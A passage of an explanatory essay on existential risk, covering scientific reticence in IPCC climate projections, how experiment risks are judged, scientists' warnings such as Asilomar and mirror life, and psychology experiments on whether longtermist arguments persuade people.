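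The IPCC's 2007 report shows how such caution can affect a forecast. New observations had revealed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models simulated. The report nevertheless assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100, with a warning about what the range left out. It could instead have given rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Individual scientists soon estimated that the rise could reach two metres.

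RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, doubted that such cases show a bias against drama. It attributed them to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, which would lead scientists to leave out anything they cannot calculate. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether scientists also leave out reassuring effects that are hard to calculate. Both habits make forecasts too low when the omitted processes mostly make matters worse. For example, the IPCC's projections had also omitted the carbon in frozen Arctic soils.

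Bold forecasts can also be wrong. Hansen supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of about 5 metres by the end of the century. The ice sheets still add roughly 1 centimetre a decade, so the first doubling has not happened. Ice loss could still speed up, and Hansen said he could not prove his doubling time. But his colleagues had a scientific reason to hesitate as well as a social one.

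A much larger comparison is evidence against least drama. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used AI language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the IPCC's six assessments and ten American and British news outlets. They compared the technical summary of each assessment with the shorter summary for policymakers, and then with press coverage. At both steps the claims shifted towards the severe end of the evidence, mainly by emphasising the larger figures within a reported range, but they stayed within ranges that the IPCC accepted.

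Roger Pielke, a frequent critic of the IPCC, notes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the same pattern appeared with three different language models. He infers that the policymakers' summaries also go beyond the research literature. But Galiani and colleagues started from the technical summaries, so their method cannot detect anything scientists had already left out of them. An assessment that omitted the collapse of an ice sheet but emphasised the high end of the remaining range would understate the worst outcome and overstate the typical one.

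### How much research concerns extreme warming?

*The Precipice* criticized climate researchers for rarely studying warming of more than six degrees. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this gap by counting how often IPCC reports mention each temperature. They compared the counts with the probability of each level of warming if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, which many scenarios project by 2100.

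| Warming | Share of probability | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | about two thirds | just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | under 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C. A follow-up count, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that only 14 per cent of mentions in the sixth assessment were of warming above 2°C. In the first four assessments, mentions were split about equally between temperatures above and below 2°C.

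Jehn and colleagues admit that counting words is a crude method. One of the 2014 IPCC reports mentions 8°C only three times, and one of those is about the temperature that suits salmon. More seriously, a search for temperatures misses many studies of floods, crops and wildlife that name an emissions scenario instead. These studies often use the highest scenario, RCP8.5, which implies more than 4°C of warming by 2100.

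The probabilities have also changed. Jehn and colleagues used estimates from 2015, before the Paris Agreement. A 2021 forecast by the statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery gives a median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with a 90 per cent chance of between 2.1°C and 3.9°C. Warming of 3°C is still quite likely on those figures, but 6°C is far outside the range.

Luke Kemp, who worked on the 2021 count, led a broader appeal for research in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues argued that scientists knew least about the most harmful outcomes, including worldwide collapse and human extinction. They asked how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine, and proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios.

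Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different research. Scientists have studied the direct effects of about four degrees of warming in some detail. They have studied much less what would happen at five or six degrees, or how a failed harvest could lead to a war. More studies of crop yields under RCP8.5 would do little to fill that gap.

The shortage may also have less to do with the habits of science than with what governments ask for. The IPCC wrote its 2018 report on 1.5°C because governments requested it after adopting that goal in Paris. Researchers who answer their sponsors' questions will neglect the worst case if the sponsors don't ask about it. The probability of the worst case is also a poor guide to how much study it deserves. An unlikely outcome may deserve more study because it would be so harmful, or less if nobody could learn much about it.

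Climate researchers can also face political attacks for lowering their worst case. When they moved away from the most extreme emissions scenario, President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, also attributed the change to the IPCC, but the new scenarios apparently came from a separate group of researchers, and the IPCC says it does not own them. The episode suggests that scientists can best protect their field's credibility by clearly labeling a worst case as one from the start.

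### What happens to people who raise speculative dangers?

Hansen believed that warnings damaged careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer suggested that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he thought those scientists were also more successful at getting research funding. After Hansen published his own paper on the climate effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

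These are one man's recollections, and Hansen went on to run a NASA institute until 2013. To show that scientists lose standing when they issue warnings, someone would have to compare the careers of researchers who did equally good work, some of whom reached alarming conclusions and others reassuring ones. Nobody seems to have done this for existential risks.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is more concerned with how people should treat such warnings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be for us to take it seriously. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on people who dismiss a danger. They have to show that it is negligible, even after allowing for the chance that they are mistaken, whereas people who raise it need to show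 only that it is not.

Hospital emergency departments already work this way. They investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. He says the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger, since some of the field's leading researchers believed it was real.

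Price's rule has the awkward consequence that almost any story about the end of the world could justify an investigation. Suppose that investigating a danger costs *c* and would certainly prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real. The investigation is worth its cost if the probability of the danger is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, a $1 million study would be justified if the danger had more than a 1 in 80 billion chance of being real.

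Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger whose threats are so enormous that even a tiny chance of their being true seems to justify paying. Price answers that we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that AI researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster are far from tiny. This answer works for AI, but it brings back the problem of standing, because a stranger with a correct warning may lack the credentials to be heard.

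The same formula would justify halting a technology at a cost of $1 trillion only if the probability were above 1 in 80,000, a million times the threshold for the study. Experts can therefore agree that a danger deserves investigation and still disagree about whether to stop the work.

### Who judges whether an experiment is safe?

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that might spread around the world. Very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation, so the reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy faster than the air radiated it away. They calculated that the loss would be greater, and they tested the bomb in July 1945.

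The physicists' best-known report on this question dates from 1946, a year after the test. It concluded that expecting the fire to spread was unreasonable, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, *The Precipice* treats the episode as an example of carelessness. A reader of the blog disagreed, recalling a declassified wartime study that found a safety margin of about ten million. The blogger replied that Ord was worried about mistakes in the model. The bomb designers had also wrongly expected lithium-7, a form of lithium, to contribute almost nothing to an explosion, and a 1954 test released 2.5 times the energy they had predicted.

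Such mistakes can matter more than the calculated risk, as Ord showed with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in 2010. The full chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. Suppose that a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the full risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the most useful thing a reviewer can do is to look for one.

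NASA faced a different unknown when it brought astronauts back from the Moon in 1969. Lunar microbes were very unlikely, and none turned up, but NASA decided that the danger justified quarantining the Apollo 11 crew and their samples for weeks. Yet it left an obvious gap. The crew opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific and climbed out into a raft before the quarantine began, so any microbes could already have escaped.

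*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) shows that American law usually lets an agency judge the risk of its own research. In 2000 a Department of Energy laboratory started a particle collider that critics feared might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could slowly consume the Earth. The laboratory's safety report used one model to put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, and called this a comfortable margin. A later version lowered the upper bound to 1 in 100,000. By comparison, other American agencies often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

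A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all roughly 6.1 billion people then alive equals about 610,000 expected deaths. That probability was an upper limit, though, and the true risk may have been zero. Physicists also pointed out that natural cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Johnson complains that the people who wanted the experiment also decided which limit was good enough. American courts have little power to review such decisions, because the main statutes on suing agencies date from 1946, before governments ran research on this scale.

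The space shuttle is better evidence that such judges are lenient. As Price recounts, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, including *Challenger*'s in 1986, which several engineers had tried to stop. The managers and engineers had similar training, so scientific habits don't explain the difference well. The managers had a launch schedule to keep, which suggests that *s*, the share of the benefit that their position rewarded, affected their judgement of *p*.

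### When scientists raised the alarm first

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering, which suggests that the habits of science do not always discourage warnings. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, who was planning such experiments, asked colleagues around the world to pause certain work that combined DNA from different species. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the next year at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most work could resume under safeguards, with stricter ones for experiments that might be more dangerous, and the US government issued similar rules in 1976.

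The feared accidents didn't happen, and officials later relaxed the rules. Asilomar was either a false alarm or a sensible test of an unknown danger, and in both cases the delay did little harm. Critics have complained that the scientists kept control of the discussion and left out biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was soon developing with the same techniques.

Physicists had less success with the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and urged a demonstration instead. The government used the bomb two months later. After the war, scientists founded a federation and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control, but they couldn't prevent the arms race the committee had predicted.

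The most recent case concerns mirror life. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", like left and right gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it. It might then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away, and they asked colleagues not to create any unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe.

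Scientists continued the discussion in 2025, including at a conference at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror life. Researchers disagreed more about which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and some of the tools for producing them would also make it easier to build a mirror cell.

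These cases show that scientists will sometimes warn against their own work. Their warnings were most successful when stopping meant giving up little. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium or earning money from one, whereas the nuclear scientists were asking a government at war to give up an advantage. But the record can't show how often scientists noticed a danger and said nothing, because few of them would have left evidence of it.

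### The cost of a false alarm

Scientists who prefer caution can point to an embarrassing episode in 1992. That January, NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical in the Arctic atmosphere, and in February they warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer in the spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The researchers were right about the chemistry, and in 2011 an unusually cold winter produced an Arctic hole comparable to some over Antarctica.

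False alarms can also cause physical harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine appeared to cause several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme.

Scientists can lose the public's trust by warning about improbable disasters, even when their forecasts are accurate. If experts issue 100 warnings about independent dangers and correctly give each a 1 per cent chance, about 99 of the disasters won't happen. A public that counts each of these as a failed forecast will stop listening, although the probabilities were right. Scientists can reduce the problem by stating the probability and the conditions in advance, as NASA might have done by stressing that the ozone hole depended on continued cold.

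Credibility is therefore a good reason to word a warning carefully, but a much weaker reason to leave a danger out of an estimate. In *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (2015), Oreskes and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky argue that reticence affects more than style. If caution lowers the estimates, officials who rely on them may build a sea wall too low, and the scientists' good reputation will make the mistake more persuasive.

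### Could science handle the worst case better?

Independent review is the natural remedy for lenient judgements about experiments. Johnson would let courts hear challenges to potentially catastrophic research without deferring to the agency. Judges know little physics, but they have no stake in whether the experiment goes ahead, and they can make each side answer the other's experts. But opponents could use lawsuits to delay harmless research for years. A standing panel of scientists from neighbouring fields might find technical errors faster, provided the agency could not choose its members.

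Independent reviewers can correct a lenient judgement only if a clear rule, or someone other than whoever made it, decides which cases they see. From 2017 the United States required a special review of experiments that might make dangerous viruses spread more easily. But the agency that funded the work decided which projects to refer, and it referred only a handful.

Research on worst cases would help most where scientists have left a process out because they could not model it. In 2021 the IPCC partly corrected its treatment of ice sheets by giving a likely range for sea level and adding that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The IPCC has not adopted Kemp and colleagues' proposal for a special report on catastrophe.

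Researchers can use structured forecasts to get a number when models cannot provide one. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the judgements of 22 ice sheet experts. They first tested the experts on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. The combined answers gave at least a 5 per cent chance that seas would rise by more than two metres if the world warmed by 5°C by 2100. Because the experts answered privately, nobody had to defend an alarming figure in front of colleagues, which removed some of the pressure Hansen described.

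Such methods have so far mostly revealed disagreement about extinction itself. The 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6 per cent took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median among 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 1 per cent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried, and the superforecasters may have given too much weight to humanity's survival so far.

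Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it about 9 per cent. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious on this question, the superforecasters more so, but one result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

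## Can people be persuaded to give future generations more weight?

Better research on worst cases could correct *p*, the cut in risk that people expect from a programme, but it would not change *V*, the value they place on avoiding a catastrophe. Longtermists want to raise *V* by convincing people that future generations matter far more than today's budgets reflect. That would reduce the neglect only if people accepted the argument and acted on it. In the past few years, psychologists have begun to test whether they do.

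### The argument for longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to a wide audience, uses a broken bottle to argue that future people count. A hiker drops and shatters a glass bottle on a forest path, knowing that a child will later walk there. The hiker should pick up the pieces whether the child will come by in a week or in a hundred years. If so, an injury matters just as much when it happens later, as critics of pure time preference also say.

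There may be a very large number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts for a million years, about 100 trillion people could still be born. The figure could be 10²⁷ if humanity spread through the solar system, and 10³⁶ if it settled the galaxy.

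People who doubt that humanity will last can still arrive at an enormous expected number of future people. A 50 per cent chance that there will be none only halves the estimate of 100 trillion. But a 1 per cent chance that a trillion people will live in every century for 100 million years makes the original estimate about 100 times larger. The most optimistic scenarios therefore largely determine the result, even for someone who thinks them very unlikely.

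The last step is that people now alive can affect how the future goes. Most of what we do has effects that fade, but extinction is permanent, so lowering the risk of it benefits every later century. Greaves and MacAskill compare efforts to lower that risk with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a $1 billion programme against extinction would do as much good as $1 billion of nets if it cut the risk by 1 in 400 million. However, nobody can measure so small a change, or easily rule out that a programme makes things slightly worse.

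### Moderate and strong longtermism

A government could accept all this and still treat the far future as one priority among several. It might spend much more on preventing engineered pandemics while keeping most of its budget for schools and hospitals. The moderate version of this view requires only particular concern that the far future goes well.

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism. They argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than before it. They take the far future to begin about 100 years from now.

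Suppose programme A would do 10 units of good in the next 100 years and 5 units afterwards, while programme B would do 2 units and then 1,000. An adviser who considered only the far future would correctly choose B, but one who considered only the next century would choose A and lose nearly all the good available. Strong longtermists think real choices are often this lopsided. But their claim covers only a few kinds of decision, mainly how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to choose. It also concerns the benefits people can expect when they decide, not how things turn out.

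Someone can agree that B does more good without agreeing that anyone ought to choose it. A doctor may think she has a special duty to her patient, however many people she could help by leaving medicine. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue separately that, on any plausible moral theory, effects on the far future should also determine what we ought to do in these cases. They believe their argument holds under most changes to its assumptions, including the assumption that total welfare is what matters, but concede that it may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value. Critics also object to the values behind it.

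### Can a civilisation have virtues?

Toby Ord wants a broader change of outlook than a new way of ranking programmes would bring. In *The Precipice* he compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power faster than wisdom, and suggests judging humanity's character as we would judge a person's. He uses the terms "civilisational virtues" and "civilisational vices" for the good and bad traits of humanity as a whole. A prudent and patient humanity would not risk its whole future for a short-term gain. Ord also suggests that our treatment of animals and the environment may show a collective lack of compassion and stewardship.

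The writer Stewart Brand, whom Ord cites, thinks that a civilisation can learn patience. People once thought environmental problems were unsolvable because nobody could solve them in a year or two. Many turned out to need decades of steady effort, and some to need centuries.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, examines whether a civilisation can literally be patient, or whether this is only a metaphor, since patience normally belongs to a person. On the simplest view, a group has a virtue when most of its members have it. But groups can also do things that no member can do alone, such as navigate a large warship. A group's rules and procedures might make it careful in the same way.

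Philosophers who accept such group virtues disagree about whether they require good motives. Miranda Fricker's account requires members to commit jointly to a good end because it is good, and to achieve it reliably. Beggs requires only that the group consistently behave well. A market that makes everyone richer through self-interested trade would be virtuous according to Beggs but not Fricker.

The ozone treaty meets Beggs's standard more easily than Fricker's. Governments have kept to its limits for decades even though scientists do not expect the hole over Antarctica to heal until the 2060s, which looks like patience. But the treaty's trade restrictions also gave countries a selfish reason to join. This may not matter to anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive, because the ozone layer recovers whatever the countries' motives.

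Sandberg concludes that a civilisation could in principle have virtues, even if it has no feelings of its own. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive structure with a high degree of coordination across time and space, and accepts that humanity may not yet be coordinated enough to count as one. The races over nuclear weapons and AI are good reasons to doubt that it is, since governments that each act prudently can still produce a reckless result together.

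Calling humanity impatient also does not explain why it neglects a risk, because the word only describes the pattern of neglect. Ord allows for this when he says that readers may treat civilisational virtues simply as "a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character". Such a diagnosis does not show whether the weakness comes from voters, officials or the lack of a treaty.

### How many people already agree?

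The psychologists Syropoulos, Law and colleagues developed a questionnaire, described in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, to measure how far ordinary people share longtermist ideas. They took statements from longtermist books, added some that ChatGPT had generated, and kept seven. One is "Positively influencing the long term future is a key moral priority of our time", which is almost word for word the moderate version of longtermism. In the final questionnaire, people rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100, separately for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years ahead.

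Most people's ratings fall as the dates get more distant. The researchers class people as high scorers if their ratings average about 75 or more for the nearest date and stay that high for the more distant ones. In the first test, 23 per cent of 542 Americans were high scorers, and the share in later online samples was up to about 25 per cent. In two national samples, weighted to match the population, it was 23 and 20 per cent.

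These high scorers are less exceptional than they sound. In the first test, the researchers set the cutoff at 79, the sample's average for 1,000 years ahead. High scorers differ from other people mainly in that their agreement does not weaken as the time in question gets further away.

An earlier version of the scale produced a result much like the bird survey's. About 900 people rated the statements for 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years ahead, with different groups starting at different dates. The groups' first ratings hardly differed, even between people who started at 100 years and people who started at 10,000. Ratings fell only when people who had started with a near date moved on to a distant one. Many people had probably not given the date much thought at first, although a longtermist could praise their first ratings as impartial.

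*Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports six studies, with 4,032 participants, in which people who cared more about the distant future also cared more about those alive now. Some critics fear the opposite. Participants placed various others in circles of moral concern around themselves. Those with stronger longtermist beliefs placed future people, people outside their own social groups and nature closer to the centre. They were also less likely to dehumanise outsiders, and they identified more strongly with their community, their compatriots and humanity as a whole. The researchers think this sense of belonging to humanity may help explain the link, but they did not show that it causes longtermist beliefs or follows from them.

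High scorers on intergenerational concern differ only modestly in personality. *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) found that they were somewhat more open-minded, conscientious and agreeable. In one study the largest difference was in agreeableness, where the two groups' averages were 0.44 standard deviations apart. At that size, a randomly chosen high scorer would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62 per cent of the time.

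None of the seven statements requires people to give anything up. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might score highly if helping the future clearly meant doing less for the present. The link with concern for outsiders has the same weakness, because people can say on a questionnaire that they care about everybody without making any sacrifice. Some people may also agree strongly with any statement that sounds kind.

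The longtermism scale is a poor guide to whether someone would make existential risks a priority. In an early study, Syropoulos and colleagues asked about 400 people what share of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction. People who scored higher did not name a clearly larger share (the correlation was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). High scorers worried more about climate change than others did, but they ranked AI lower on their list of concerns.

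In another study, people who scored higher on longtermist beliefs were more willing to sign up for a longtermist newsletter and to imagine giving away a tenth of their income. Both links disappeared once the researchers controlled for general altruism, concern about one's legacy and several similar traits. Longtermist beliefs may therefore add little to the generosity that some people already have, although controlling for such closely related traits can also hide a real effect.

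### A lecture, four pages and ten dollars

Experiments can show more directly whether the argument persuades anyone. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three experiments with American volunteers, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance.

The first study had 1,033 participants. One group read four pages of MacAskill's book, another watched the first ten minutes of a lecture by him, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then completed the Longtermism Beliefs Scale and said how far they supported legal reforms to protect people living between 100 and a million years from now.

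The second experiment, with 969 people, used the same materials, but readers also spent at least three minutes writing about the pages. The researchers told participants that one of them, chosen at random, would receive $10, and asked how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that pays for work to protect humanity's future.

The third experiment, with 844 people, dropped the book and gave the control group a better comparison, a ten-minute Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. Participants could then earn money for the same charity by searching pages of numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second one. Each page earned the charity 10 to 30 cents and the participant nothing.

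The table gives the effect sizes, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Material | Effect on beliefs | Other outcome | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book pages | 0.21 | Support for legal reform | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| 1 | Lecture | 0.43 | Support for legal reform | 0.30 |
| 2 | Book pages and writing | 0.09 (could be chance) | Donation | 0.21 |
| 2 | Lecture | 0.21 | Donation | 0.19 |
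| 3 | Lecture | 0.23 | Work for the charity | about 0 |

The lecture raised longtermist beliefs every time, including when compared with the other philosophy lecture, so the effect did not come just from watching a philosopher for ten minutes. But the changes were small. In the third experiment, the average score was 71 among people who had watched MacAskill and 66 among those who had not.

The lecture clearly increased support for reforms to protect people who will live 1,000 or more years from now, but the increase for people living 100 years from now was small enough to be due to chance. MacAskill's argument seems to have made people discount the distant future less, as he intended. This may be less useful for policy than greater concern for the next century, because most of the existential risks that governments could reduce today threaten people within that time.

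The donations are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they appear. With about 1,000 participants competing for one $10 prize, promising all of it to charity cost a person one cent on average. People who had just heard that the future matters may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for. The readers in the second experiment gave more than the control group although their beliefs had hardly changed, so something other than persuasion, perhaps the writing task, may have influenced them.

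The lecture made no difference to how many pages of numbers people volunteered to search, a task that took real effort. Both groups volunteered for about 3.4 pages out of a possible 15. Syropoulos and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect, on the grounds that the lecture raised beliefs and people with stronger beliefs did more pages. Each extra point on the belief scale went with 0.04 more pages, so a rise of about five points should have added 0.2 pages.

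That calculation assumes that stronger beliefs cause people to work more. The researchers assigned the lectures at random, but not the beliefs, and people who were already kind or diligent might both score higher and do more pages. If so, a lecture could raise someone's score without making them more willing to work. An effect of 0.2 pages would also be easy to miss in a study of this size, so the result does not prove that the lecture had no effect on effort.

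### Do people know how many others agree?

If supporters of future generations stay quiet only because of pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that few others agree, advocates might not need to change anybody's values. Showing these supporters how many people agree with them could encourage them to speak up.

Psychologists tested this in eight preregistered studies with 6,464 American participants in total. They first asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people about 20 proposals, such as reports to Congress on how laws will affect future generations. Each proposal had the support of at least 70 per cent of them, and a majority of Republicans supported each one except a law to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy. A second sample of 1,000 guessed how many Americans would support each proposal, and on average their guesses were 28 to 46 percentage points too low.

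Support is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the researchers had chosen the 20 most popular of 50 proposals and described them without mentioning any costs. Hardly anyone would oppose a committee to make sure that spending on future generations is "honest and successful". Several proposals, including a retirement age of 75 for federal judges and more accessible polling stations, also had little to do with catastrophe.

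That choice also partly explains the size of the mistake. People with no idea how popular a proposal is may guess about half, which will be far too low if the proposal is one of the most popular on the list. The average guess was about 41 per cent in the national sample and 51 per cent in a later one, so many people may have been unsure what others thought rather than convinced that others disagreed.

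Correcting the mistake changed people's answers. In a further study of 796 Americans, half saw bar charts of the actual support for ten proposals. Their average estimate of public support rose from 52 to 76 per cent, while the control group's stayed at about 50. Their own support was also higher than the control group's, at 5.03 against 4.71 on a six-point scale, an effect size of 0.37.

The same research programme also tried moral argument. Some participants imagined the broken bottle, read the main principles of longtermism and wrote briefly about what they could do for later generations. In a national sample, this increased their concern for future people by 0.32 but their support for ten proposals by only 0.06, a rise that could be due to chance. In an earlier online sample, support had risen by 0.21. The bar charts increased support more than the moral argument did, but the comparison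 is rough because the two studies used different proposals and different kinds of samples.

Americans also underestimate how far ahead other Americans look, but by a smaller margin. Law, Young and Syropoulos, in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, surveyed two samples of about 500 people, matched to the population on age, gender, race and party. One sample gave their own views and the other guessed the average American's. The researchers counted each generation as 25 years and allowed answers of up to 50 generations.

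| Question | Average view | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| After how many generations does moral concern end? | 28 | 21 |
| How many should society consider in its decisions? | 17 | 13 |
| How many should the government consider? | 16 | 13 |

Sixteen generations is 400 years, far beyond any budget or election. But these figures are averages, and people disagreed widely. The answers about moral concern were so spread out that many must have been near the top or bottom of the range, and few can have been close to 28. Some people seem to care about nearly every generation on the list, and others about only the first few. Law and colleagues did not test the effect of telling people the true figures.

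Nobody in these studies wrote to a politician, voted or joined a campaign, so it is uncertain whether better information would lead people to speak up. Such information might matter most for politicians. A minister who wrongly thinks that voters are indifferent to the future expects little reward for protecting it, which lowers *s*, and a reliable poll could change that without any moral argument. But voters may approve of a proposal without caring enough to reward anyone who carries it out.

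### From agreement to action

Sceptics of moral persuasion object that we often accept a principle without changing what we do. Two findings fit that objection: the lecture did not make people work harder, and longtermist beliefs were only weakly linked to pledging money. But these experiments are not a fair test of lasting change, because the researchers measured every outcome within minutes of the lecture or exercise. The effects might disappear within a week, or they might grow if people went on to read more and talk to friends. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Americans, and from one small group of researchers.

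An average change in attitudes can hide large effects on a few people, which may matter most to a movement. If one viewer in a thousand changed career after watching a lecture, a popular video of it could recruit many researchers and officials. An experiment with 430 viewers would have about a 65 per cent chance of including no such person, even if it followed them for years. Persuading a few people deeply may do more to reduce existential risks than raising the whole public's agreement by five points, though it would not by itself change how most people vote.

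Coleman and colleagues' short course on expected value failed to change participants' priorities. Those priorities were harder to change than the beliefs in the lecture studies, because participants in those studies could agree that the future matters, and support laws to protect it, without ranking it above anything else they cared about.

Unlike the course, MacAskill's lecture also argued that people born in a thousand years count as much as people alive now. The lecture could therefore succeed where the course failed if people put health care above preventing extinction because they give unborn generations little weight, but probably not if they do so because they doubt that anyone knows how to prevent it.

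Researchers could find out by showing the lecture to half of a large sample and, a month later, asking everyone to divide a fixed budget among preventing extinction, health care and schools. They could also ask how much each person thinks the money would reduce the risk. If the lecture changed how people divided the budget but not their estimates of the risk reduction, that would be good evidence that the argument had raised *V*.

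## What other ways of thinking about the long term have been proposed?

Longtermists ask people to count everyone in future generations and give each person full moral weight. Other writers also want humanity to think further ahead, but they appeal to duty, ancestry, ecology or the sight of Earth from space. People unmoved by a calculation involving trillions of possible lives might still accept that they owe something to the generations after them.

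### Hans Jonas and the duty to keep humanity going

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that earlier moral codes dealt only with the near term because people had so little power. Farmers ploughed and sailors fished, but the land and the sea recovered. "Love thy neighbour" and similar rules concerned people alive at the same time, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for the effects their actions had long afterwards.

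In Jonas's view modern technology changed this, because its effects build up over time and many are irreversible. He did not think older principles could cover these effects. Immanuel Kant had held that people should act only on principles everyone could follow without contradiction, but Jonas saw no contradiction in a generation enjoying itself and letting humanity end. He therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It applies mainly to public policy, since a private person can rarely endanger the species.

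*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a conference paper on Jonas, notes that he starts from responsibility itself, which includes a responsibility to make sure there will be people after us who can bear it. Some longtermists start instead from a need to create happy people. People who doubt that adding happy people makes the world better can therefore still accept Jonas's duty.

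Jonas also cared about what kind of humanity survived. He worried about drugs that control behaviour, and he doubted that a cure for ageing would be a blessing, because a world without death would have no room for children. Some longtermists hope for changes like these, which he might have considered disastrous.

Jonas admitted in 1972 that he could not prove the duty, and wondered whether any ethics could restrain such great powers without a sense of the sacred. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he tried to derive the duty from biology. He argued that living things strive to stay alive, so nature already contains purposes, and that having purposes is better than having none. But Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas conceded that this last step exploits a preference his readers already have.

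### Should bad forecasts count for more?

Jonas also argues in his book that when humanity's survival may be at stake and nobody can predict the outcome well, a forecast of doom should count for more than a forecast of bliss. Scholars often trace the precautionary principle to this book. The principle allows a government to restrict an innovation that could be disastrous before anyone has proved that it is.

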